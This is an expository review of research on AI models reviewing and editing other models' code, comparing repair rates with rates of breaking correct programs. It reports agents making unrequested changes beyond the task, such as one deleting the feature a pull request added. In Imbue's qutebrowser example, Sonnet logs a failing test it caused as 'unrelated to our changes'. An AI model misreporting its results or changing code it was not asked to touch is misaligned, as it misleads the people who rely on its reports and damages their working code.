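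The model that writes better code is not always better at repairing it, so a developer who picks an editor by its score as a writer may pick the wrong one. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, measured the two skills separately on short functions. In Rust, Grok 3 wrote correct programs for 83.5% of the problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 79.3%, but when given a standard set of buggy programs, Claude repaired 80.5% and Grok 70.7%. In Python, GPT-4o was narrowly the best writer of three models and the worst repairer. Because the models were told that every program was faulty, these figures don't measure how often a model breaks a correct program, which is what made Codex's review of Claude fail.

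No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with other pairs of models. One of the closest is Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), in which GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed code and documents by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Flash scored no higher than Claude did when Claude reviewed the same work in a fresh session. GPT-5.4's overall score did not differ significantly from Claude's, but the two found partly different errors. Of the planted errors that at least one of them caught, both caught about 41%. A different model can therefore catch errors that the model that wrote the work misses. However, the reviewers only listed errors and did not edit the work, so the experiment did not test whether repairs add new bugs.

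### When the reviewer comments and the writer edits

Several studies report that a pair of models, even modest ones, outperforms either model alone, which seems to contradict the loss that Codex caused. In most of these studies, however, the reviewer writes a critique instead of editing the code, and the model that wrote the draft can use or ignore it.

Miller (2026), in *Review Beats Planning*, paired two open-weight models small enough to run on graphics cards rented for about $2 an hour. A coding model with 14 billion parameters wrote each program, a general model with 32 billion reviewed it, and the coding model made any corrections. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python functions with extensive tests, the share solved rose from 78.0% to 87.8%. The reviewer alone solved 84.1%.

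The reviewer was the stronger model, so this experiment is closer to Claude reviewing Codex than to Codex reviewing Claude. The pair reportedly beat both of its members, but Miller turned on the larger model's step-by-step reasoning for reviews and turned it off when measuring its solo score. With reasoning on, the larger model might have matched the pair by itself.

The gain also shrank on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, where the score rose only from 67.5% to 69.8%. Miller attributes this to the task descriptions. HumanEval+ gives detailed instructions and examples, while an MBPP+ task is typically one line and a single test, so the reviewer has to guess what the program should do. The two sets differ in other ways too, but a vague task would plausibly hinder any reviewer, who cannot tell an error from a choice the task left open. When Miller had the larger model write fuller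 specifications before reviewing, the MBPP+ score did not rise.

Miller reports only totals for these reviews, so it is unknown how many working programs they broke. There are counts for a different arrangement, in which the larger model planned each solution before the smaller one wrote it. With these plans, the smaller model got 15 programs wrong that it had got right alone, and the total fell to 75.6%. In seven cases it used a library that the plan suggested but did not import it. In another, the task contained a name deliberately misspelled as `delimeter`, and the larger model corrected the spelling, so the program no longer matched the tests.

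*PairCoder* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison with Codex and Claude because it tested weak reviewers on a strong writer. Its system borrows from pair programming, in which one person types and another watches for mistakes. The "driver" model writes a program, the "navigator" model criticizes it, and the driver revises it. The paper tested every combination of 13 models on the original HumanEval problems.

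GPT-4 solved 86.6% of the 164 problems alone. Its score rose with ten of the 12 weaker models as its first navigator, or reviewer, and fell with the other two. Eight of the ten gains were smaller than three problems. The largest was with WizardCoder, which solves 72% alone and raised GPT-4's score to 89.9%. ChatGLM Turbo raised it to 89.6%, although it solves only 30% alone. The two losses came with the two weakest models. One of them, Baichuan2, solves 16% alone and lowered GPT-4's score to 83.5%. GPT-4 scored 91.0% when it reviewed its own work, higher than with any of the weaker reviewers.

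The gap between most of these weak reviewers and GPT-4 was much larger than the gap between Codex and Claude, yet the reviewers did less harm than Codex. One likely reason is that a false alarm can't break anything unless the writer acts on it. In an exchange between two copies of GPT-3.5 in the appendix of *PairCoder*, the navigator reported an extra bracket that wasn't there, the driver returned the same program, and the navigator approved it. An editor with the same mistaken belief might have changed the line. The navigator also missed a real bug. Chen and colleagues present the exchange as a success, but the approved function returns 18 for an example in the task whose stated answer is 7.

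The comparison is still loose. The models are older and the problems easier than those of Xiang and colleagues, the pair could go through several rounds, and the two models swapped roles when the navigator kept finding errors. The weaker model may therefore have ended up writing a program recorded under GPT-4 as driver, and much of a weak driver's score may come from GPT-4 taking over. That could explain why Baichuan2 scored 16% alone but 77% with GPT-4 as its first navigator. As in Miller's study, only the totals are available.

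Leaving the final edit to the writer doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. The model solved 77% alone, and still 77% when a separate copy reviewed each program and the writer revised it. With two independent reviewers, it solved 75%. The figure rose to 87% only when the study added a critic, another copy that challenged the review before the writer saw it, and repeated the cycle until the reviewer and critic agreed at once that nothing was wrong. Some of that gain may come from the extra rounds rather than the critic. Because all the copies were the same model, the experiment didn't test whether a critic would also filter out a weaker reviewer's false alarms, or whether Claude would have kept its 13 working programs if Codex had only been allowed to comment on them.

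## What editors do to programs that were already correct

When most drafts already work, as Claude's did, whether editing improves the results depends largely on the damage rate, which is how often the editor breaks a correct program. The most direct way to measure it is to give an editor only correct programs, because the editor must then have caused any failure.

Some studies report the damage rate, and others report the share of correct programs that the editor changed at all. The share changed is usually much larger because many needless edits leave a program working. The small-model experiments below report the damage rate, while most of the experiments with newer coding agents report the share changed.

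### Repeated bug-hunting on contest programs

Wang-Lin and colleagues took 20 problems from CodeContests+, a collection of programming-contest problems with added tests. For each problem they picked 40 C++ programs by human contestants, some correct and some faulty, typically about 40 lines long. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, looked for bugs in each program and fixed what they found. The edited program then went back to the same model for up to 100 rounds, and the model did not see earlier versions.

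The table gives the rates per round at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. The last column is the crossover baseline, r/(r + d).

| Editor | Edit format | Programs at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Harmful above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Search and replace | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| Gemini | Whole file | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
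| Qwen | Search and replace | Correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
| Qwen | Whole file | Correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
| Gemini | Search and replace | Faulty | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Gemini | Whole file | Faulty | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |
| Qwen | Search and replace | Faulty | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
| Qwen | Whole file | Faulty | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |

The repair rate exceeded the damage rate only when Gemini rewrote whole files that had started out faulty, and that gap is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. Because those runs began with faulty programs, the 7.3% damage rate measures how often Gemini broke programs it had repaired in an earlier round, not how often it broke drafts that were correct from the start. When programs did start out correct, the damage rate for whole-file rewrites was four times the repair rate for Gemini and six times for Qwen, although Wang-Lin and colleagues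 describe repair and damage as similar for such rewrites.

Both models had much lower damage rates at temperature 0.7, where word choice is partly random. Gemini's rate for whole-file rewrites of correct programs was 16.5% at temperature 0 and 1.5% at 0.7. The drop probably reflects longer runs rather than more careful editing. At temperature 0, a run stopped as soon as a version of the program recurred. At 0.7, it could continue for 100 rounds, so a program that the model had stopped changing would add many rounds without damage to the average.

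When the programs were correct at the start, Gemini's search-and-replace edits at temperature 0.7 repaired 2.0% of the currently faulty programs and broke 21.6% of the currently correct ones per round. By the earlier long-run formula, the share of correct programs would eventually fall to about 8%. That figure is only a rough guide, because the rates evidently depend on more than whether a program is currently correct. When the programs were faulty at the start, the same editor repaired 0.7% and broke 18.7% per round, which implies a long-run share of about 4%.

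Some of the damage may have occurred because the editors saw the program but not the problem it was meant to solve, so they had to guess from the code what it should do. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, where the reviewers had the problem statement, the damage rates for a single pass were 2.8% to 12.3%. Those reviewers were also far more capable models than Gemini and Qwen, so the comparison can't show how much a problem statement would have helped the weaker two.

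Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest another reason, which they did not test. There are many correct ways to write a program, but a model may treat only one of them as correct. It can substitute its own version when it rewrites the whole file, but when it may change only one passage, it has to work within an approach it treats as wrong. If this explanation holds, a stronger writer's unusual but correct solution would be especially at risk from a weaker editor.

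The drafts came from people, so the repair rates are probably higher than they would be on another model's work. Choi and colleagues measured how often recent models repaired bugs from different sources. GPT-5.2 fixed 67.7% of human-written bugs, but only 19.7% of those in wrong solutions by a small Qwen model and 17.3% of those in wrong solutions by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A Claude Sonnet model fixed 76.4%, 15.7% and 13.4%, respectively. These figures don't measure how often the models damaged correct programs.

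### Edits that undo each other

At temperature 0, a model makes the same edit each time it receives the same program. So if a run returns to an earlier version, it will repeat the same sequence of edits forever. Wang-Lin and colleagues call this a pseudo-bug-fixing cycle, and it was much more common with search-and-replace edits than with whole-file rewrites.

In one example, a program multiplied a running total by `l - k + 1`, the length of a stretch of text. Gemini changed this to `l - k`, changed it back in the next round, and kept alternating. Its explanations contradicted its edits. In the first round it criticized `l - k`, which was not in the program, and argued for `l - k + 1`, which was, but then replaced `l - k + 1` with `l - k`. In the second round it criticized `l - k + 1` and then restored it. A plausible explanation of a bug is therefore weak evidence that the bug exists, or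 even that the edit matches the explanation.

Some cycles alternate between a correct and a faulty program, so whether the final version works depends on which round the run stops on. A script could detect these cycles by comparing each new version with all earlier ones. That would end the loop but would not show which version to keep.

A run could also settle on one version for reasons that had little to do with correctness. The program stayed the same when the model answered "None", meaning that it saw no bug, but also when the model reported a bug and then supplied a replacement identical to the original or quoted a passage that was not in the program. In one run, Gemini claimed that a `break` statement ended a loop too early, then replaced the passage with an exact copy. Counting the programs that survived therefore overstates how many the editor judged to be correct.

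### An internal direction that controls editing

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for the source of this behavior inside Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. They asked Qwen whether each program contained a bug and kept those it classified with at least 90% confidence. They averaged the activations separately for the programs Qwen labeled buggy and those it labeled correct, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space that a researcher can add to or subtract from the model's activations as it runs.

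Subtracting the direction stopped Qwen from editing, so it broke no correct programs and repaired no faulty ones. Adding the direction made runs slightly longer, but many of the extra edits quoted code that did not exist. The script could not apply those edits, and the runs ended.

They also tried the direction on very short programs. When they added it, Qwen described a program that prints "Hello, World!" as both correct and buggy in the same sentence. When they subtracted it, Qwen described the misspelled output of a program that prints "Hello, Word!" as correct.

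Because Qwen's verdicts defined the two groups, the direction reflects Qwen's judgment of a program rather than whether the program passes its tests. Turning it up or down changes how often Qwen reports bugs but doesn't make those reports more accurate. An editor with Qwen's rates would do less harm with the direction turned down, but only because it would stop making edits.

### Llama 3.2 revising its own programs

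Reitich ran a simpler test, with one revision instead of a loop. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 Python tasks derived from MBPP, and 357 passed their tests. Llama then made two separate revisions of each of the 357 original programs. The prompt for one contained only the task and the program, and the prompt for the other also included material on the task that Mistral had generated.

| | Revision alone | With Mistral's material |
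|---|---|---|
| Passing programs broken | 28 of 357 | 100 of 357 |
| Damage rate | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Broken in this condition only | 11 | 83 |

The breakage rate rose by 20.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 24.9). Because the programs, the instruction and the tests were the same in both conditions, the added material must have caused the extra breakages.

As Reitich points out, the test measured only the damage from revision. It left out the 603 programs that failed at first, so it can't show how many of them revision would have repaired. At Llama's low baseline of 37%, revision alone would have made up for its damage by repairing 28 of the 603, or about 5%. With Mistral's material added, revision would have had to repair 100, or about 17%. Adding the material could still have been worthwhile if it led to at least 73 more repairs than revision alone.

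If a strong model's programs were correct 95% of the time, an editor that broke more than 5.3% of the correct ones would do net harm, even if it fixed every wrong one. Llama broke 7.8% of correct programs when it had no outside material. That rate comes from 357 programs, so its margin of error runs from about 5.5% to 11%, and even the low end is above the 5.3% limit.

In a separate arithmetic experiment, Reitich counted both the answers that were corrected and the ones that were made wrong. Llama solved 83.8% of 500 problems alone, and Mistral solved 34.6%. When Llama solved the problems again with Mistral's worked solutions in view, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right answers wrong, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. That damage rate, 27.2% of the originally right answers, is close to the one on MBPP. The stronger model still wrote the final answers, but the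 weaker model's solutions were enough to mislead it.

### Needless edits by newer agents

Recent coding agents still change programs that need no change. Gloaguen and colleagues tested five models from late 2025 and 2026 on reported bugs that had already been fixed. The models needlessly changed program code in 35% to 65% of cases. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran a smaller version of this test, with ten tasks and five attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick submitted a change in 60% to 90% of attempts. Only GPT-5 declined often, in 40% of attempts. Mehta's higher rates may partly reflect the scoring, since Mehta counted any submitted change, while Gloaguen and colleagues ignored changes to tests, comments and documentation.

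Neither study reports how many of these edits broke a working program. If 95% of the drafts were already correct, an editor that changed 35% of the correct ones would do net harm if more than about 15% of those changes broke the program, even if it fixed every flawed draft. If it changed 65% of them, the limit would be about 8%.

Gloaguen and colleagues used another model to classify what Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. Of the runs that ended in a needless edit, 87.1% included a fix for a similar problem that nobody had reported, and 47.1% included a change with no effect on what the program does. People who checked a sample applied the "no effect" label less often than the model had. The fixes for unreported problems are more worrying because they change the program's behavior.

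In both studies, the correct code was a fix that human developers had written and accepted. The tests are still closer to a weaker model editing a stronger one's work than the human authorship suggests. Sonnet 4.6 could resolve about 72% of the issues by itself, so it would probably have failed to write more than a quarter of the fixes it judged. There is no breakdown showing whether it interfered more often with those fixes.

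The most recent test suggests that more capable models are not necessarily better at leaving correct code alone. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had three Anthropic models review and fix five pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) that were already correct. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, left the code unchanged in nine of its 25 runs, while Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 edited it in all 25 of theirs. In five runs, Fable deleted the feature that the pull request was meant to add, so it damaged the code at least 20% of the time. However, with only five pull requests, all five deletions could have come from the same one. None of the models edited anything when an outside checker had first reported that there was nothing to fix.

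*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested deletion on a larger scale. It gave models 6,345 patches that had already resolved their issue and asked them to justify each piece of the patch and drop any piece they couldn't justify. The model reviewing each patch was either the one that had written it or a closely related model. The models dropped 1,238 pieces of program code, and 425 of these, or 34%, were needed. A second grading method put the share at 21%. The 425 needed pieces came from at most 425 patches, or 6.7% of the total. The models also found only about a third of the unnecessary code.

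A mechanical rule also broke working patches. It removed a piece of code whenever the project's existing tests and the agent's own tests still passed without it. About 11% of the patches then failed the task's tests, because the removed code handled cases that the other tests didn't cover. The guard in the earlier median function is the kind of code this rule would delete.

There is also some evidence that agents leave working code alone. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* looked at 2,939 successful patches that agents kept editing after their own tests passed. The later edits changed program code in only 208 of them. In the rest, the edits changed only tests, documentation or settings, or cancelled each other out. These agents had just seen their own work pass, whereas an agent given a bug report has a reason to believe that something is wrong.

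### Telling the editor that the code may be correct

Instructions that imply a fault make needless edits more common. When Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to edit the code to address the report, the share of runs in which correct code was left alone fell from 60.5% to 36.5% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 65.0% to 56.5% for Sonnet 4.6. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that received a mistaken complaint about code they had already tested edited it in 56% to 80% of cases. Even asking for an explanation and a fix along with a verdict makes models reject more correct programs, according to *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026).

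Telling the editor that the program may be correct does not always help enough. Wang-Lin and colleagues used a search-and-replace prompt which stated that the program "may or may not contain bugs" and allowed the answer "None", but Gemini still broke 29% of correct programs per round and Qwen broke 42%. An explicit option to change nothing worked better for the agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, but those agents were more capable and could run the code to see whether the reported bug occurred.

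The option also had a drawback. Gloaguen and colleagues gave the same agents 150 tasks in which GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, had left an incorrect fix in the code.

| | Sonnet 4.6, report only | Sonnet 4.6, may change nothing | GPT-5.4 mini, report only | GPT-5.4 mini, may change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code edited | 35.0% | 19.5% | 39.5% | 11.5% |
| Incorrect fix repaired | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

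Needless edits fell by 44% for Sonnet and 71% for GPT-5.4 mini, while repairs fell by 31% and 45%. If the same share of needless edits breaks something under both instructions, the damage rate falls proportionally more than the repair rate, which is a good trade for a strong writer's drafts. But there were so few repairs that their drop could be due to chance. The incorrect fix itself seriously hindered both models. Without it, Sonnet resolved 27.3% of the same tasks and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 24.4%.

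Giving the editor better evidence may reduce this trade-off. Sonnet was more likely to leave correct code alone in runs where it checked the repository's history or tried to reproduce the bug before editing. Adding a test for the bug, which passed because the bug was gone, raised the share of runs without a needless edit to 72.7% for Sonnet and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. More reasoning time made no significant difference to GPT-5.4 mini.

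*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* evaluated a related method, in which the agent writes down what it has tested before it replies to a complaint. Needless edits after mistaken complaints fell to between 23% and 50%, partly because the agent could ask for a failing example instead of rewriting code that worked. A blanket rule to stand firm had the same weakness as turning down Qwen's internal direction. One model following such rules ignored more than half of the valid bug reports on unfinished code. When the same model wrote down what it had tested, it attempted a fix for all 11 of those reports.

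## Repairs and unrequested changes in larger code

In a real repository, a fix may span ten files, and other code may depend on details missing from the bug report, so an editor has many more chances to make unrequested changes. Few experiments have tested a weaker model editing a stronger model's work on code of this size. The closest is *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), a blog post by Imbue, which develops one of the two review tools tested.

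Imbue started with 175 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro and used subsets of them for different experiments. The reviewed tasks came from Ansible, which automates the setup of servers, and qutebrowser, a web browser. Claude Opus wrote a patch for a task, a review tool (Imbue's own Vet or Claude Code Review) commented on it, and a new session of Claude Sonnet or Claude Opus edited the patch in response. The editor had no record of how Opus had reached its solution and no access to the hidden tests. Imbue scored each patch four times and kept the lowest score, so a patch that passed only sometimes counted as failing.

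The review tool found the errors, and the editor decided what to do about them and wrote the change. With Sonnet as the editor, the trial tests whether a weaker model can safely apply a critique, but not whether it could have found the errors itself.

Editing did not significantly change the average score, and in more than 70% of trials the score did not change at all. Imbue argues that many of these edits still improved the code. In one patch, Opus never set a flag recording that the program had finished its setup, so the program repeated the setup on every call. The editor set the flag, but no benchmark test covered that change. Such tests would also miss equally small damage. The post gives no totals for repairs and breakages, so neither rate can be calculated for the trial.

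A smaller experiment does give a damage rate. Imbue took 15 patches that passed every test and had Vet review them. Vet raised issues in eight, six for missing tests and two for a logic error or a possible crash. After editing, one of the 15 patches no longer passed, a damage rate of 6.7%. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The range includes the 5.3% limit for a writer that is right 95% of the time, so the sample is too small to show whether the arrangement would be worth using on a strong writer.

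### Three patches

In one case, Opus had correctly fixed a bug in how qutebrowser reads colors given as percentages. Vet commented that the patch lacked tests. Sonnet added them, but also rewrote the rounding, which Vet had not criticized. When Sonnet ran the project's tests, one failed because of the new rounding, but Sonnet logged the failure as "unrelated to our changes" and finished. A script that rejected any edit that made a passing test fail would have rejected Sonnet's.

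A much larger loss occurred in an Ansible patch involving SELinux, a Linux security system. Opus had changed ten files, and Claude Code Review reported a memory leak, a typo and some unused code. Imbue gave Sonnet these comments in two forms. The full comments explained each problem and ran to over 6,000 characters, while the summaries had under 1,000.

| | Opus's draft | Sonnet, summaries | Sonnet, full comments |
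|---|---|---|---|
| Lines Sonnet changed | – | 4 | 113 |
| Tests of the requested change passed | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Tests of existing behavior passed | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Total | 16 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

With the summaries, Sonnet fixed all three problems without breaking anything. With the full comments, it restructured the code across eight files, and every test of the requested change failed. Judging by the totals, the restructured version did pass the one existing test that Opus's draft had failed. All-or-nothing scoring would have missed this damage, because the draft already failed one test.

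Given an accurate critique, the weaker model, Sonnet, repaired the third patch just as well as Opus did. Opus had written the original patch, which added a feature to Ansible's firewall module and passed 22 of 23 tests. Claude Code Review identified two issues, and the edited patch passed all 23 tests whether Sonnet or Opus applied the comments and whether the comments were long or short.

### Long comments and permission to skip

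Imbue also counted how many lines the editors changed in 64 trials on 16 tasks.

| Editor | Comments | Average lines changed | Largest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |

A few very large edits account for much of the difference. If each combination ran once per task, leaving out its largest edit would lower the averages with full comments to about 26 lines for Sonnet and 8 for Opus, and those with summaries to about 10 and 6. Even then, Sonnet's edits with full comments would be larger on average. With summaries, its edits were usually not much larger than Opus's, but it occasionally rewrote far more.

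Imbue suggests that the long explanations gave Sonnet enough material to devise its own solution and get it wrong. This idea fits the SELinux case, but the experiment does not test it directly. A long comment may also make the problem seem to need a large change.

Imbue originally told Sonnet to fix the issues in the comments. It then tried softer instructions, such as to address an issue only when confident, or to skip any that the editor could not fix safely. The exact wording of these made little difference. According to the post, they all reduced Sonnet's unrequested changes and eliminated its most severe losses, while Opus behaved much as before.

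In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, permission to change nothing reduced repairs as well as needless edits. Imbue's softer wording could also have prevented useful repairs, but Imbue does not discuss how many. Imbue rated the SELinux memory leak as a hard issue, yet Sonnet fixed it when given only the summaries. An editor with permission to skip hard issues might have left the leak in place.

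### Measuring edits against the smallest fix

Line counts alone don't show how much of an edit was necessary, so *When Models Edit Too Much* used bugs with a known smallest fix. The study took working solutions to 400 Python problems and put one or two small bugs into each, for example by changing `<` to `<=` or shifting a list index by one. The functions averaged about ten lines. Reversing the bugs never changed more than two lines, and in half the tasks it changed a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

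The researchers compared each model's version with the faulty function and counted the tokens that had been inserted, deleted or replaced. They divided this count by the length of the longer version, then subtracted the same figure for the smallest fix:

excess edit distance = distance of the model's edit − distance of the smallest fix

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The smallest fix has a distance of 0.01. If a model replaces 31 tokens, its fix has a distance of 0.31 and an excess of 0.30.

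The second measure is added cognitive complexity. A function's cognitive complexity score rises with each branch or loop, and rises further when one is nested inside another. The study subtracts the correct function's score from the score of the model's version. Both measures cover only repairs that passed the tests.

Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and excess distance matched the majority's view of which was easier to review in 94.8% of the decided cases. However, a legitimate alternative repair can also have a high excess distance. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid local fixes of a different kind, and four were unclear.

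One prompt asked each model to fix and complete the function. A second prompt added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table gives the results without and then with this addition, for three models with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Passed the tests | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% → 93.0% | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.11 → 0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% → 83.3% | 0.30 → 0.16 | 1.02 → 0.75 |
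| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% → 81.0% | 0.39 → 0.23 | 2.31 → 1.35 |

Across 50 model settings, the added request for less change lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and reduced added complexity by 26.6%. It also raised the average pass rate by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings. This gain suggests that some of the original failures came from changes that fixing the bug did not require.

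Stricter wording can reduce unrequested changes further. With Qwen3-14B, asking for the smallest possible patch cut excess distance from 0.123 to 0.035 and raised the pass rate from 79.0% to 80.8%. Every prompt involved a faulty function, though, so the results do not show whether a model would leave a correct one alone.

### Do weaker models change more?

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, models that fixed fewer bugs generally made larger edits. Under the ordinary prompt, the average excess was below 0.15 in every setting that fixed at least 85% of the functions and above 0.26 in every setting that fixed fewer than 75%. The larger edits may partly explain the lower fix rates, since a model that rewrites more has more chances to fail.

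There are also clear exceptions, so a model's success rate is only a rough guide to how much code it will change. Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed slightly more functions than GPT-5.5 with less than half the excess. Among Qwen2.5-Coder models, which differ mainly in size, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

GPT-5.5, which powered Codex in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, had about four times the excess distance of Opus 4.7, which powered Claude. This is consistent with Codex breaking more of Claude's working programs, but it doesn't establish the cause, because the coding systems and prompts differed and Xiang and colleagues did not measure edit size.

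To identify the extra changes, the study had GPT-5.5 classify 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, with the repairing model's name hidden. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again instead of correcting the existing solution. A repair could fall into several categories. In the most extreme example, GPT-5.4 fixed an error that needed a one-line change by deleting five lines and inserting 60, most of which handled kinds of input not mentioned in the task.

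*When Models Edit Too Much* describes a more worrying problem called contract drift, a change in a function's output or side effects. It appeared in 35% of these repairs. For example, one function wrote each processor measurement on its own line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug but saved all the measurements as a single JSON array. The tests still passed, but a program that read the file line by line would no longer work. When the study classified all 8,195 passing repairs, it labeled about a fifth as contract drift. That figure is rough because five models that classified the same sample agreed only moderately on this label.

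Training can also make a small model's edits more conservative without making it better at repair. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a passing one scored 0.1 minus its excess distance. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 thus scored worse than a failed one, and GPT-5.5's average excess under the ordinary prompt was almost exactly 0.3. On programs with one bug each, training cut Qwen's excess from 0.089 to 0.024, while its pass rate barely changed, from 74.5% to 75.3%. On real Java bugs, excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, but the model fixed only about 7% of them both before and after training.

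### When editors delete code that was needed

Average complexity can rise even while editors delete necessary code. If an editor removed the empty-list guard from the earlier median function and added a needless check elsewhere, the net added complexity would be zero. If the missing guard caused a test to fail, the average would exclude that repair. *When Models Edit Too Much* included damaged guards among its injected bugs, and models passed the tests on 79% of the functions with such a bug. But repairing a damaged guard doesn't show whether a model would keep a correct one.

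There are individual examples of lost guards, such as the one Codex deleted from its segment tree. The closest evidence on how often this happens comes from refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. The risk is different there because the model is told to simplify the code.

Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *REFINE*, had three models refactor 450 Java files from 15 open-source systems. A program first listed each file's "code smells", signs of poor structure such as an overlong method. The model received the file, the most important smells and an instruction to preserve the public methods, which other parts of a program can call. Automatic checks then compared the old and new versions.

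| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells removed | 68% | 73% | 68% |
| Change in total branching complexity | −0.5% | −21% | −7% |
| Files that failed the check on conditionals | 45 (10%) | 63 (14%) | 55 (12%) |
| Files that failed the check on error handling | 19 (4%) | 34 (8%) | 17 (4%) |
| Files that failed the check on public methods | 30 (7%) | 62 (14%) | 26 (6%) |

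GPT-5.5's edits left total branching almost unchanged, yet a tenth of its files failed the check on conditionals, which shows that a total can hide losses. Gemini would look like the best of the three editors by the usual quality measures, since it reduced branching most and removed the most code smells, but it also failed all three preservation checks most often.

These failures are only possible bugs, because Waseem and colleagues checked the text of the code without running it. A model could fail the check after safely merging two conditions, or pass it after changing what a condition means. A fourth check, on assertions and deliberate failures, reports losses in exactly 193 files for each model, although the models edited in very different ways. That coincidence suggests a fault in the measurement, so the check's 43% figure should not count as evidence of deletion.

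The study also found that Opus made larger edits than GPT, the reverse of the order found on small bugs. In the outputs that reduced smells, Opus 4.8 changed an average of 75 lines per file and GPT-5.5 changed 47. Opus also split many more methods into smaller ones. The two comparisons used different Opus versions, but they also used different tasks, and a model that makes small bug fixes may still make large changes when the prompt asks for better structure.

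The instructions and workflow also mattered. On 150 of the files, Waseem and colleagues compared their procedure with a simpler prompt that asked the same models to reduce code smells and preserve behavior. With the simpler prompt, the models removed public methods in 112 of 450 outputs, compared with 46 under the full procedure, and the median edit was 65 lines instead of 14. Because the full procedure added planning, checks and retries together, the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

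*RefactorAssist* (2026) examined 300 test failures in code that language models had refactored. Incomplete code accounted for 11.3% of them, unhandled edge cases for 9%, and added functions or variables for 13.7%. Missing code was thus a substantial cause of failure, though an unhandled edge case does not necessarily mean the model deleted a guard. The figures cover only failures that tests caught, so they do not show how likely refactoring is to break a program.

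The most suggestive result on weaker editors comes mainly from documents other than code. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models long series of reversible editing tasks in 52 fields. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then be told to merge the files again. A perfect editor would recover the original. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or altered about 25% of the content on average, and all 19 models averaged about 50%.

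Laban and colleagues then separated deletion from corruption by counting items, such as the ingredients in a recipe. They treated a drop in the count as deletion and the rest of the loss as corruption. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted it. The weaker models also lost more overall, so they must have deleted more than the strongest did. The count can miss a deletion if a model drops one item and invents another.

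Python was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved at least 98% of the Python files after 20 edits, so the pattern in recipes and ledgers may not carry over to code. But the models had to transform a file and then restore it, and nothing in the instructions suggested that a guard was a bug or unnecessary. Preserving code under those instructions is easier than deciding which parts of another model's draft are needed.

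About 80% of the total loss came from rounds in which a document's score fell by at least ten points, while other rounds left the document almost intact. Similarly, many of Sonnet's changes in Imbue's trial were harmless, but an occasional one was severe. Someone who tries an editor on only a few files could easily miss this risk.

There is therefore little evidence on whether a weaker model removes needed complexity when it repairs a stronger model's code. In the earlier experiment where models dropped needed code from working patches, each model reviewed its own work or that of a closely related model. No published study appears to count the guards, error handling and special cases that weaker models delete in such repairs. Such a study would need tests for each of these features in the stronger model's draft.

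### What pull requests on GitHub record

AI review of AI-written code is already common enough to study in public repositories. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents in records from January 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 248,641, or 8.8%, received at least one review from an AI product. In 45,269 cases, the reviewer was a different product from the one that wrote the code. The most common such pairing was Codex as writer and GitHub's Copilot as reviewer.

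The data cover the reviewers' comments and their timing, but not whether anyone accepted a suggestion, what changed afterwards or whether the tests then passed. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb recommend linking the reviews to later commits, test results and reversals, which would be a first step toward measuring repairs and damage.

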